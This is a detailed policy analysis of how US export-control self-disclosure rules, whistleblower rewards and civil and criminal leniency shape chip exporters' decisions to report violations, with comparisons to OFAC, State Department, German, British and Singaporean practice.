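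For an exporter, these tools matter mostly because they create a record. In the proposal, the chipmaker would probably run the timing servers, so it would often learn of a diversion before BIS did. If it stayed silent, it would be withholding data that BIS could subpoena. But a chipmaker might prefer not to have the data at all. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew of the plan to divert them. BIS guidance forbids firms from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but declining to build a new monitoring system is different from ignoring a warning.

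The Chip Security Act would take that choice away by making the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, included the act, but both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

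### Rewards for whistleblowers

Location checks do not cover software, sensors or machine tools. Employees know about all of these, and a reward gives them a reason to report violations. The Treasury's existing rewards for tips about banking and sanctions cases do not clearly extend to cases that involve only export control violations.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a separate programme at BIS to reward informants. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which summarises the House version as introduced, the programme would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of any collected fine above $1 million. People who are not US citizens could claim, which matters because much diversion happens abroad. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation and let them sue employers who punished them.

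The Senate passed its version unanimously in May 2026, according to Senator Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Senators had replaced the original text, so the final terms may differ from the House version. A House committee had advanced the companion bill in April, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The act does not appear to have become law by early December, and it is not among the three export control bills that Techkoll lists in the defence bill.

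The bill copies the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. That programme has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to the *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research suggesting that whistleblower bounties bring in substantially more high-quality tips. Export cases may be harder, since the fine has to come from someone the United States can reach, and a smuggler's shell company may have no money to collect.

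The effect on a firm depends on how many people know about the violation. Suppose each employee who knows about the $10 million shipment has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. If ten people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 18 per cent. Combined with an existing 10 per cent chance of detection, this brings the total to about 26 per cent, well above the level at which the company discloses it. At the two-person trading company, the same assumption adds less than 4 percentage points to a 5 per cent chance, and the company stays silent. But a reward on a $20 million fine would be $2 million to $6 million, which might tempt even one of two partners.

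Rewards also put the firm under time pressure, because it can lose its discount for self-disclosure once an employee has told BIS. This favours a quick report over a long internal investigation. Rewards give employees a reason to skip the compliance department and go straight to the government, so a firm that wants to hear first has to make internal reporting safe. They also give firms another reason not to audit, since every auditor is a possible informant.

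### The race to report

Other companies can know about a violation too. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and a freight company before it reaches the buyer. If only the first to report gets lenient treatment, each company has to worry that another will report before it does.

Suppose an exporter and a distributor both knew that a sale was illegal. Each faces a $20 million penalty, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the sale without a report from either. The first to report pays $5 million, and the other pays the full $20 million. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first.

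| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | $2 million | $20 million |
| **Report** | $5 million | $12.5 million |

If the exporter and the distributor trust each other, both stay silent. But the exporter does better to report if it thinks the distributor is more than 29 per cent likely to do so. A lone violator with the same discount would report only if the government's own chance of detection reached 25 per cent. Distrust between the partners can therefore partly make up for BIS's shortage of staff.

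In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2004) argues that leniency can deter cartels (groups of firms that secretly fix prices) and organised crime because it protects members who betray the group, which makes joining riskier for everyone. Spagnolo also proposes giving the first informant the fines that the others pay, which in theory would deter the crime completely. Motta and Polo think paying offenders is generally politically unfeasible. In export control, it would also encourage distributors to arrange illegal sales and then report them for the reward.

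BIS offers a milder incentive to firms that report somebody else. In April 2023 it announced that a company whose tip about another party led to an enforcement action could earn credit towards a future penalty of its own, even for unrelated conduct. This raises the chance of detection for the firm's competitors at almost no public cost. But the credit is worth most to firms that expect to need it. An exporter with a clean record gains little from it, though it may still want to report a rival that took its customers by breaking the rules.

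It is less clear how quickly cartel members rush to report. *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications* (Vasant and Hirst, 2024) quotes US and European officials as saying that immunity requests were increasing. The top US official said that applicants often found a fellow cartel member had already applied. Idowu and colleagues note that MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel.

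Gärtner and Zhou's *Delays in Leniency Application* (2012) examined European cartel decisions from 1996 to 2012 and found that more than three-quarters of first applicants came forward only after the cartel had collapsed. Nearly 40 per cent waited at least a year after the collapse, and more than half applied after the authorities had raided the firms. Gärtner and Zhou point out that officials have a reason to exaggerate the race to confess, since firms are more likely to confess if they fear that others will. Applications came faster after 2002, when Europe guaranteed full immunity to the first applicant instead of leaving the reduction to officials' discretion.

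The race to disclose first is probably weaker in export control than in cartels. It requires at least two parties that know of the violation and fear US penalties, and a buyer in China may be satisfied with the deal and out of reach of US enforcement. A chipmaker that did not know its distributor planned to divert its chips has no liability to escape, so it has no need to hurry.

These late applications bear on whether the discount should survive the opening of an investigation. In Motta and Polo's model, the agency opens a case and the firms can confess at once or make it prove their guilt. A confession ends the illegal profits for a while, so the discount has to make up for those as well as for the fine. Let *q* be the chance that the agency proves its case unaided, *F* the full fine, *R* the reduced one, *L* the profit lost while the conduct stops, and *δ* the value today of a dollar received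 next period. Firms that collude confess if

*q* > (1 + *δ*)(*L* + *R*) / [*δ*(*L* + *F*)].

With a fine of $20 million, lost profits of $2 million and *δ* at 0.9, a firm will confess in return for a full waiver if *q* is above 19 per cent. With a 75 per cent discount, *q* must be above 67 per cent, and with a 50 per cent discount no value of *q* is high enough. Motta and Polo conclude that an agency that offers leniency should waive the whole fine, even though this makes collusion cheaper, and that the offer has to cover firms already under investigation. In their model, no firm confesses before a case opens, because the chance of paying a fine is still too small.

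This conflicts with reserving the full discount for firms that report before the government has a lead. Chen and Rey (2012), in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, offer a way to reconcile the two. They find that some leniency before an investigation is always worthwhile, and that it should remain available afterwards if the agency is unlikely to prove the case without help. They also favour limiting it to the first informant, whereas Motta and Polo found that limit counterproductive in an earlier version of their model. For BIS, this supports offering a smaller reduction to the first firm that comes forward after a case begins, and withdrawing it once investigators can prove the violation themselves. That may take years for a diversion through three foreign resellers, but only an afternoon for a false customs form.

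## Writing the civil disclosure rule

The US rule on self-disclosure of civil export violations is section 764.5 of BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text dates from September 2024, and BIS does not appear to have amended it since. Reports go to the Office of Export Enforcement, which investigates violations for BIS.

### First notice and full account

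A firm that discovers a significant violation should send BIS a short notice as soon as possible. The notice, which can be an email, names a contact person and describes the general nature and extent of the suspected violations. If the goods have left the country but someone could still stop them from reaching the buyer, the firm can notify BIS orally and confirm in writing later.

The firm then has 180 days to deliver a full account of what it shipped, when and how the violation happened, the value and classification of the goods, and the names and addresses of everyone involved, including foreign companies. It attaches the supporting invoices, shipping papers and emails, and one of its officials certifies that the account is true. A false statement in the account is a separate violation.

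If the full account arrives on time, BIS treats everything in it as disclosed on the day the first notice arrived, even violations missing from that notice. Suppose a server maker learns that a distributor sent restricted machines to an unlicensed buyer, and BIS receives the company's notice on 5 March. On 20 March BIS opens an inquiry after a competitor's tip. In July the company's lawyers find that a second distributor did the same. If the full account reaches BIS by 1 September, both sets of shipments count as disclosed on 5 March, before the inquiry began.

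The rule counts a first notice sent before the full report is complete, which is probably its best feature. If only a complete report counted, a careful firm would wait for its lawyers to finish, and the government would hear nothing in the meantime. But the first notice does not have to include the buyer's name or the location of the goods, which BIS needs to stop the next delivery. A better rule would require the firm to include both if it knows them.

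A firm that misses the 180-day deadline does not commit a new violation, but it may lose some or all of its credit. It can request more time before the deadline, but it must show that it began its review promptly, worked as fast as accuracy allowed and considered interim fixes, and it must propose a timetable. In return, the director of the enforcement office can require the firm to agree to pause the five-year limitation period. Otherwise, a firm could use the extension to let old shipments become too old for BIS to act on. A shipment that was four and a half years old at the first notice reaches the five-year limit at about the time the full account is due, and each extra week could bring another shipment to that limit.

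BIS recommends that the firm review the five years before its first notice, the same length as the limitation period. The review is optional, but a firm that goes back only two years gets no credit for older violations that BIS later finds. If Congress extends the limitation period to ten years, as the pending bills propose, BIS will have to decide whether to recommend a ten-year review. A longer review would cost firms more and might discourage some from reporting at all, but a five-year review would miss half of the period in which violations can still be penalized.

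### The fast track for minor violations

For minor or technical violations, a firm can send a short description, which can be a spreadsheet. BIS will generally respond within 60 days of the final submission with either a letter closing the matter or a warning letter. Typical cases are a harmless error in a customs filing, records lost in a flood, or the use of the wrong licence exception when another would have covered the shipment. A firm can bundle several of these into one report each quarter, but only if they occurred in the preceding quarter, so it cannot bundle three-year-old paperwork errors found in an audit.

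The fast track makes reports quicker to process, but it depends on firms classifying their own violations correctly, and the regulation is unclear about how to do so. Section 764.5 defines a minor violation as one without any aggravating factors "as defined in section III(A)" of the penalty guidelines. Read literally, that refers only to factor A, wilful or reckless conduct, so a careless shipment of sensitive equipment to a military buyer would count as minor. BIS evidently did not mean this. Its *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), which published the rule, describes a minor violation as one without any of the aggravating factors in the guidelines, and these include harm to national security. The regulation advises firms in doubt to use the full procedure.

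### What makes a report voluntary

A disclosure earns credit only if the Office of Export Enforcement receives it before that office, or any other US agency, has both learned substantially the same information from another source and started an investigation or inquiry into it. A tip alone does not disqualify the firm. If an employee writes to BIS on Monday and the firm's notice arrives on Wednesday, the firm still qualifies unless an agency opened an inquiry in between.

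The two-part test is more generous than a rule that cuts off credit at the first tip, and it gives firms a reason to report even when they suspect that someone else already has. But a firm cannot safely wait, because it cannot tell whether BIS or the FBI has begun an inquiry.

A firm that is too late to get credit for voluntary disclosure can still reduce its penalty by cooperating. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* lists "exceptional cooperation" as a mitigating factor whether or not the firm disclosed the violation itself. Such cooperation can include handing over foreign records promptly, helping with a case against someone else, or agreeing to suspend the limitation period. The reduction for late cooperation is at BIS's discretion, whereas voluntary disclosure halves the upper limit of the base penalty. This is consistent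 with the argument for offering a smaller reward once an investigation is under way.

The person who files the report must also act with the full knowledge and authorisation of the firm's senior management. A compliance officer who writes to BIS without permission has not made a disclosure for the firm. This stops a firm from claiming credit for a worried employee's tip, but it can delay the report by days while the board debates. BIS has a looser test for violations of its rules on foreign boycotts, where authorisation can also come from a person with authority to make such disclosures. Under that test, a firm could authorise its head of compliance in advance and report the same day. There is no obvious reason to apply the stricter test to a diverted shipment, where speed matters more.

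### Dealing again with goods exported unlawfully

A firm that knows a violation has occurred may not sell, service, move, finance or otherwise deal with the goods involved. A firm that has disclosed an unlawful sale of a machine clearly knows about the violation, so sending an engineer to repair the machine could be a second violation. The ban also applies to a firm that knows of a violation but hasn't told BIS, though disclosure puts the firm's knowledge on record.

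Section 764.5 lets the firm ask BIS, when it makes its disclosure, for permission to deal further with the goods. BIS's licensing staff decide after consulting the enforcement office. If they approve, later dealings of the kind described in the request are not violations. The permission does not cancel liability for the original export, and the firm still needs a licence to send the goods on to another country if the regulations require one. Bringing the goods back to the United States requires only a notification. A firm whose only violation was an error in its customs filing needs no permission, but it has to correct the filing first.

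Since 2024, anyone can apply for this permission, not only the firm that disclosed. That helps an innocent company that bought a second-hand machine and then learned it had left the United States illegally. But the section sets no deadline for BIS to answer. For a manufacturer with service contracts to honour, months without an answer could cost more than the fine, and a firm that expects such a delay has one more reason not to report. A deadline for a first reply would be an easy improvement.

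When the embargo on Libya ended in April 2004, BIS solved this problem for the whole country. Much of the American equipment there had arrived illegally, and nobody who knew this could lawfully repair it. BIS allowed companies to work on the less sensitive equipment without a licence if they reported how it had got there within 90 days of starting. Companies that had taken part in the illegal exports did not qualify and had to disclose their own violations, so BIS got a record of old smuggling routes from companies with no reason to hide them.

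### How the current rule came about

BIS invited firms to report their own violations long before the current text. Its *Voluntary self-disclosure* (2010) already "strongly encourages" disclosure, and BIS added the 180-day deadline in 2013. The larger changes are in what a firm can expect in return.

BIS (2016) rewrote its penalty guidelines to make civil penalties more predictable and to align them with the Treasury's. The new guidelines capped the dollar amounts in ordinary cases and set percentage reductions for some mitigating factors, such as up to 25 per cent for a first violation. A firm's lawyers could then estimate the penalty before deciding whether to report.

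Three memoranda then changed the policy without changing the regulation. The first, in June 2022, separated minor disclosures from serious ones. According to *Higher Penalties, Other Measures Seek to Incentivize Export Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS would assign an agent and a lawyer to each potentially serious disclosure, and the Justice Department would add a lawyer in the most serious ones. The memorandum also introduced settlements without a fine for violations that deserve more than a warning letter but are not egregious and did no serious harm to national security. In these settlements, BIS suspends a denial order on condition that the firm trains its staff or improves its controls.

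Under the April 2023 memorandum, BIS would count it against a firm if the firm found a significant violation and chose not to report it. The memorandum also offered firms credit for reporting violations by others. In January 2024 the third memorandum made reporting easier, with the short form for minor violations, quarterly bundling and the wider right to ask for permission to deal with unlawfully exported goods.

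BIS wrote all this into the regulations in September 2024 and went further than the memoranda by removing the 2016 caps and percentages. BIS said codification would put the whole policy in one place and make it legally binding. The rule binds the agency only loosely, though, because BIS issued it without public notice and comment, as the statute allows, and could replace it the same way. Section 764.5 also states that it gives nobody an enforceable right, so a firm that follows every step cannot sue for its discount.

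### Calculating the penalty

BIS first decides whether a case calls for a fine. Many violations are isolated mistakes, and without aggravating factors these often end with a warning or a letter closing the case. If BIS wants a fine, it sets a base penalty, which depends on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. The director of the enforcement office decides whether a case is egregious, looking mainly at whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much harm the export did.

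The table applies the calculation to a single unlicensed $10 million transaction, for which the statutory maximum is $20 million. The last column gives the figure under the guidelines that applied until September 2024.

| Case | Base penalty | On $10 million | Before September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | Up to $5 million | $125,000 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | Up to the transaction value | Up to $10 million | $250,000 |
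| Egregious, disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |

BIS then lowers the figure if the firm has repaired its controls or cooperated exceptionally, or if BIS would probably have granted it a licence had it applied. BIS raises the figure for deliberate concealment or a pattern of violations, but never above the statutory maximum.

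For a large transaction in a non-egregious case, the 2024 change multiplied the possible base penalty by 40. BIS thought the caps made fines too small to matter. It gave the example of a $100 million transaction, on which a firm that disclosed an ordinary violation faced a base penalty of $125,000, or 0.125% of the transaction's value. The caps also had the odd effect of raising the base penalty for firms that split their sales, because they applied to each violation. Ten disclosed shipments of $1 million each had a combined base penalty of $1.25 million, ten times the figure for a single $10 million shipment. Under the current formula the two are equal.

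The change had the opposite effect on small transactions. The old guidelines rounded transaction values up to the next step in a schedule, so an undisclosed, non-egregious sale of $100,000 had a base penalty of $170,000. It is now at most $100,000. For a disclosed sale, the base penalty was half the transaction value, $50,000, and is now at most that amount. The discount for reporting a sale of this size has fallen from about 71 per cent to 50 per cent. If BIS charges the full amounts and the firm considers only fines, reporting now saves money only when the chance of detection is above 50 per cent, up from 29 per cent. BIS may not have intended this, since its explanation of the change is mostly about high-value transactions.

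The words "up to" also mean that a disclosure halves the upper limit of the base penalty, but not necessarily the penalty itself. If BIS would have settled the undisclosed $10 million case for $4 million, it could still charge $4 million after a disclosure and stay within its guidelines. The firm cannot check what it would have paid without disclosing.

Whether BIS calls a case egregious matters as much as whether the firm discloses it. A disclosed egregious case has the same upper limit, $10 million, as an undisclosed ordinary one. Even if a firm thinks its case is ordinary, its report may give BIS evidence that the case is egregious. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*, a law firm's analysis of the 2024 rule, therefore describes disclosure as still "a fact-dependent decision".

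The pending bills to raise the statutory maximum would widen this gap. They include a Senate version from June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). In the $10 million case, the bills would double both egregious figures, to $20 million and $40 million, but leave the ordinary ones unchanged, because BIS ties those to the transaction value. A firm unsure whether its case was egregious would then take a much bigger risk by reporting.

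### When silence makes the penalty worse

Until BIS changed its policy, a firm that found a significant violation and did not report it lost only the penalty discount for disclosure. The guidelines included a note that failure to disclose did not count as concealment. In 2024, BIS deleted the note and added an aggravating factor for firms that uncover a significant violation of their own and deliberately choose not to disclose it. BIS argued that nondisclosure can add to the harm by keeping the government from taking steps that a firm cannot take itself.

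BIS attached no number to the new factor, so its effect on a penalty is hard to estimate. It adds nothing in a case that already deserves the maximum. It matters most in ordinary cases, especially if a failure to disclose can make one egregious. The guidelines are unclear about whether it can. They give factors A to D substantial weight in deciding whether a case is egregious, and they describe factor D as "individual characteristics". But the 2024 rule made failure to disclose factor D and moved individual characteristics to E. BIS seems to have forgotten to update the reference. Even if factor D does not count toward that decision, BIS could now treat a failure to disclose as concealment, which falls under factor A and carries the most weight.

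In the earlier example of a hidden $10 million violation, an audit raises the chance of detection from one in ten to three in ten. Here we assume that the violation was an honest mistake and that BIS charges the top of each range, and we count only fines. If the firm never audits, its expected fine is a tenth of $10 million, or $1 million.

| | Without the new factor | If silence makes the case egregious |
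|---|---|---|
| Never look | $1 million | $1 million |
| Audit, then stay silent | $3 million | $6 million |
| Audit, then disclose | $5 million | $5 million |

Without the new factor, the firm that audits stays silent, because $3 million is less than $5 million. With it, the firm discloses, as BIS wanted, but the audit leaves it $4 million worse off than if it had not audited, compared with $2 million before. The change therefore gives firms that have already investigated themselves a strong reason to report. But it also worsens Arlen's problem, because a penalty that depends on knowledge further discourages other firms from investigating.

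BIS's guidelines partly address this problem. They treat a business process designed to keep managers from knowing as an aggravating factor, and they give a firm credit if its compliance programme uncovered the violation and the firm then reported it. The best answer is to close cases of honest mistakes without a penalty. If the firm in the example expected its disclosure to end with a warning letter, the audit would save it $1 million, less the cost of the auditors and lawyers. BIS closes many cases this way, but it does not promise to.

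The regulation gives no test for when a firm has "uncovered" a violation and sets no deadline for the firm to decide whether it has. An auditor's suspicion is probably not enough, and a firm that investigates properly and concludes in good faith that it broke no rule has not chosen to hide anything. A sensible firm will keep a record of why it did not report, knowing that BIS may subpoena that record. The new factor does not cover minor violations, so a firm can leave those unreported without adding to its penalty, which spares BIS many trivial reports.

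### Germany's immunity for reported mistakes

German law contains the kind of promise that BIS avoids. Under section 22(4) of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, the authorities do not pursue certain negligent breaches as administrative offences if the firm discovered the breach through its own checks, reported it and took reasonable steps to prevent a repeat. The firm must report the breach before the responsible authority opens an investigation. A firm that audits can therefore know in advance that it will not be fined for a covered mistake.

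As enacted in 2013, the exemption covers mostly procedural breaches, such as missed reports and faulty paperwork, and leaves out the negligent export of goods without a required licence. It would not have helped the firm with the $10 million shipment. In practice it covers breaches similar to those handled by the American fast track, but it guarantees an outcome that the fast track only makes likely.

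The case for extending the guarantee to unlicensed exports is that audits are most valuable there. The objection is that a complete waiver would also remove the incentive to take care before shipping. If firms face no penalty for negligence they find and report afterwards, some will ship first and check later, and by then the goods may be in a weapons laboratory. A small fixed fine for reported negligence would preserve some of that incentive. The government would also have to determine early whether the breach was really negligent, since a firm hiding something worse would also call it a mistake.

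### The Treasury's set reductions

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, uses fixed formulas much like those BIS abandoned. According to Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a blog post written by the AI model Claude, the penalty in an egregious case starts at the statutory maximum, or half of it if the firm disclosed. In other cases, it starts at half the actual transaction value, up to $188,850, if the firm disclosed, and at an amount from a schedule based on the transaction's value if it did not.

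For small transactions, disclosure often cuts the starting penalty by more than half. The penalty for a $5,000 violation starts at $10,000 if undisclosed, because the schedule rounds up, and at $2,500 if disclosed, a reduction of 75 per cent. For a $10 million transaction that is not egregious, the penalty starts at $377,700 without disclosure and $188,850 with it. For a sale of the same size, BIS could start at up to $10 million without disclosure and up to $5 million with it. One transaction can break both sets of rules, so a firm may know almost exactly what it would owe one agency but have only a very high upper limit for the other.

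In September 2026 the Treasury gathered its penalty procedures for most sanctions programmes into a new part of its regulations. This will let it delete more than 100 near-duplicate sections, according to *OFAC Consolidates Sanctions Penalties Rules, Amends Syria Terrorism List Regulations* (2026). The penalty formulas remain in separate guidelines. The new part commits OFAC to publishing its penalties and settlements at least monthly, with the firm's name, the amount and whether the firm disclosed the violation, so other firms can check whether disclosure lowers penalties in practice.

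The Treasury uses formulas in some areas, but not under its rules on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, set out in its *Voluntary self-disclosure*. There, it considers whether a firm disclosed, how promptly it did so, and whether the Treasury already knew of the conduct. These rules are much newer than the sanctions programmes, and an agency with few past cases has little basis for choosing a percentage.

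### Discretion at State, and in Britain and Singapore

The State Department's rule for arms exports, 22 CFR 127.12, lets the department decide whether to treat a disclosure as a mitigating factor. The department counts a failure to report against the firm. A firm has 60 days after its first notice to give a full account, a third of the time BIS allows. Organisations that handle both arms and goods controlled by BIS have to follow both rules. Under SIU System's *Handling Export Violations and Taking Corrective Actions*, for example, the American university system's director of export controls considers BIS's guidance for violations of BIS's rules and State's guidance for violations of the arms export rules.

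For the most sensitive destinations, State requires disclosure instead of relying on incentives. Anyone who knows of an actual or proposed transfer of defence articles to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, must inform the department immediately. This kind of duty makes silence unlawful and the size of the discount less important. But it works only if the firm fears the penalty for breaking it, and a firm that hid the sale can also hide its failure to report. It also puts an honest firm in a difficult position if the report could expose its staff to prosecution. A narrow duty to report diversions of the most sensitive items might still be worthwhile for BIS, because it would reach companies that did nothing wrong and so have no penalty to reduce.

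British authorities also have discretion. HM Revenue and Customs, which enforces export controls, encourages exporters to report their own breaches and takes those reports into account when deciding how to respond. It can send a warning letter, accept a payment in place of prosecution, or refer the case to prosecutors. Singapore Customs has a voluntary disclosure programme that covers strategic goods, and it also decides case by case how lenient to be. A firm that ships through Singapore has to decide separately whether to report to BIS and whether to report to Singapore Customs. Each report carries its own risks, and either government may pass on what it learns.

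### Certainty or discretion

A firm decides whether to report before it knows what BIS will do, so an unpredictable discount will influence it less than a predictable one. Cautious firms will assume the worst. In the $10 million case, a firm that expects BIS to settle an undisclosed violation for $4 million, but fears the full $5 million if it discloses, will stay silent, even if it is wrong about BIS. European cartel members came forward sooner once the first applicant was guaranteed full immunity.

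The certainty of a published percentage also helps officials resist the temptation to fine disclosing firms heavily. When a firm confesses to a serious violation, the official handling the case has a strong incentive to press for a large fine, since the agency already has the confession. Each such fine makes the next firm less likely to come forward, but a later official will have to deal with that.

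BIS gave two main arguments for discretion in 2024. The first was that the caps had made some penalties trivial, which is a good argument against low caps but has little to do with discretion, because BIS could have kept a fixed formula and set it at half the transaction value. The second was that assigning percentages to some factors but not others had led firms to think they were entitled to reductions, when aggravating factors could cancel them out. BIS is right that no schedule can cover every combination of facts.

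Another argument against fixed penalties is that firms can plan around them. If a company knows that a reported violation will cost it $125,000, it can compare that with the profit on the sale. If it then broke the rules deliberately, its case would be egregious and the cap would not apply. But a company can also save money by checking its customers less carefully because it knows the penalty for an honest mistake will be low, and BIS would find this much harder to prove. Uncertain penalties make such planning harder. High fixed penalties would too, and honest firms would still know what a violation would cost them.

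It seems best to fix the discount and leave the starting penalty to BIS's discretion. BIS would set that penalty using all its factors, then halve it if the firm had disclosed in time. If the starting penalty were $8 million, a firm that qualified would pay $4 million. BIS would publish both figures, so that other firms could see the reduction and compare the starting penalty with those in similar cases where nobody disclosed. An official could still inflate the starting penalty to offset the discount, but the inflated figure would be public. BIS could revise the percentage every few years as it learned more about its chance of detecting violations, with the new percentage applying only to later disclosures.

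Some cases should be excluded from any guarantee. The government needs to be free to withhold the discount from a firm that deliberately sold to a weapons programme, and this would deter few honest firms from disclosing. For everyone else, the fixed discount should come with a promise that a firm will not lose its export privileges if it makes a timely and complete disclosure of a violation that was not wilful. At present, firms have to report without knowing whether they will lose those privileges.

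## Joining civil and criminal leniency

Even a guaranteed civil discount would not bind prosecutors. The documents a firm gives BIS may show that a manager knew the sale was unlawful, and BIS can pass them to the Justice Department. The firm therefore has to weigh what all the agencies together might do.

In the example of the $10 million shipment, reporting costs $11 million and getting caught costs $80 million, of which $60 million comes from criminal charges and lost export rights. Suppose the firm can't tell whether its sales manager knew that the shipment needed a licence. If it tells only BIS, it still sees a one-in-ten chance of losing the $60 million, so reporting costs $17 million on average. If it tells prosecutors too, they will certainly investigate, and they have an even chance of finding a wilful violation. If they then decline to charge the firm and take only its $2 million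 profit, reporting to both costs $12 million on average.

With these numbers, though, telling prosecutors is worthwhile only if the firm is at least 83 per cent confident that they would decline to prosecute. A less confident firm will tell only BIS, or nobody if it thinks detection is unlikely. A vague promise from prosecutors can therefore reduce the number of disclosures BIS receives.

### Where to file, and when

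A firm reports separately to each agency whose rules it may have broken. It can report an unintentional error, such as a clerk entering the wrong product code, to BIS alone. If the violation may have been wilful, the firm also needs to report to the Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles export control and sanctions crimes. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control And Sanctions* (2026) reports that on 30 March 2026 the division told companies to send these reports directly to it.

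Prosecutors and BIS use different tests for whether a report is in time. A report must reach prosecutors "prior to an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation", according to the law firm alert *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity*. A firm that has just had a call from a journalist may therefore be too late for prosecutors but still in time for BIS, which withholds credit only once an agency has opened an inquiry.

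Telling only BIS is risky if the violation turns out to be wilful. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains that, under the Justice Department's current policy, reports made only to regulators "generally do not qualify". Prosecutors can make an exception for a report made in good faith, but a firm can't plan on it because the decision is at their discretion. Even without an exception, they may count the report as cooperation. A firm that tells only prosecutors gets no credit from BIS, which gives credit only for reports that its own enforcement office receives.

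Using the 180 days that BIS allows for a full account can put a firm's chance of leniency from prosecutors at risk. A firm might send BIS a first notice, spend five months finding out who knew what, and go to prosecutors only after finding a damning email. By then BIS may already have brought prosecutors in. The safe course is to notify both at the start, but that means raising the possibility of a crime before the firm knows whether there was one.

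The Justice Department could remove the trap by treating a timely notice to BIS as timely for its own purposes, provided the firm contacts prosecutors within, say, 30 days of finding signs of wilful conduct. Firms could then report honest mistakes to BIS without also notifying prosecutors as a precaution. Some firms would be slow to recognise signs of wilful conduct, but the documents they have to give BIS would often show when they first had that evidence.

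If an employee whistleblower has reported a violation both inside the firm and to the Justice Department, the firm can still qualify by reporting it as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report. The 2026 policy added the words "as soon as reasonably practicable", so a firm can now be too late even within the 120 days.

A report also doesn't count as voluntary if the firm already had to disclose the misconduct to the Justice Department. So if Congress required firms to report diverted chips to prosecutors, those firms could no longer earn a declination by reporting. A duty to report to BIS would apparently leave the declination available.

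### From the 2016 guidance to presumed declination

Until 2016, firms reported export violations to BIS, State or the Treasury, which could refer a case to prosecutors. In October of that year, the National Security Division asked firms to report potentially criminal violations to it as well. Firms that did so became eligible for a smaller penalty and possibly a non-prosecution agreement, according to Akin Gump's *DOJ Establishes Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program for Criminal Violations of U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2016). Neither was guaranteed, but under the guidance, firms that failed to disclose would "rarely qualify" for a non-prosecution agreement.

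A December 2019 revision made the offer firmer. A firm that reported, cooperated fully and repaired its controls could now presume it would get a non-prosecution agreement and pay no fine, though it still had to give up its gains. Aggravating factors removed the presumption. The factors listed in Jones Day's *DOJ Policy Increases Incentives for Self-Reporting of Potentially Willful Trade Violations* include sensitive items, buyers of heightened concern, repeated violations, significant profit, and the involvement or knowledge of senior management. A firm with such factors might have to plead guilty, but prosecutors would limit the fine to the gross gain or loss.

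The division's March 2024 policy kept this presumption and also allowed prosecutors to decline a case altogether. They declined to prosecute a biochemical company and, in April 2025, the Universities Space Research Association, whose employee had secretly made an illegal export.

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department replaced the policies of its separate divisions with a single one for all corporate crime except antitrust. It follows the Criminal Division's policy of May 2025 almost word for word. Prosecutors now "will" decline to charge a company that meets four conditions:

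- It voluntarily reported the misconduct to an appropriate criminal office of the department.
- It cooperated fully, which includes giving up the facts about every individual involved.
- It repaired the problem promptly and appropriately.
- The case has no aggravating circumstances.

The company still has to surrender its gains and compensate any victims. Even if there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors can decline the case, but they don't have to.

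Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. Steptoe called it "a materially more favorable result for companies" in export cases, while JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* found no significant new incentives. Both can be right, since the Criminal Division had already offered these terms for other crimes. An exporter pays about the same as under the 2019 presumption, when it also gave up its gains and paid no fine. The benefit is that it avoids an agreement with years of conditions.

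The aggravating circumstances now cover, in general terms, the nature and seriousness of the offence, how egregious or pervasive the misconduct was within the company, how much harm it caused, and the company's criminal record. The policy no longer mentions sensitive items, dangerous buyers or senior managers. Prosecutors can presumably still consider these under the broader headings, but exporters have less specific guidance than they had in 2019. Any criminal resolution in the past five years counts against a company, even for unrelated conduct, as does an older one for similar misconduct, so some multinationals will have an aggravating record whatever they report.

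A company may narrowly miss a declination because it reported in good faith but too late, or because its case has an aggravating circumstance. If it cooperated and fixed the problems, it gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, with no outside monitor and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the low end of the federal sentencing range, unless the aggravating circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious. The Criminal Division had previously promised the full 75 per cent. All other companies can get at most 50 per cent off, so a company that narrowly misses a declination may get no larger a discount on its fine than one that never reported.

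The near-miss path still makes reporting much safer. Suppose that in the $10 million example a company that fails to get a declination loses $15 million instead of $60 million. Telling prosecutors is then worthwhile if the company is at least about 23 per cent confident of a declination, rather than 83 per cent. But WilmerHale point out that a company may have a good argument that its conduct was not a crime, and may not want to give that up for a large fine over something prosecutors might never have discovered.

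### Bosch

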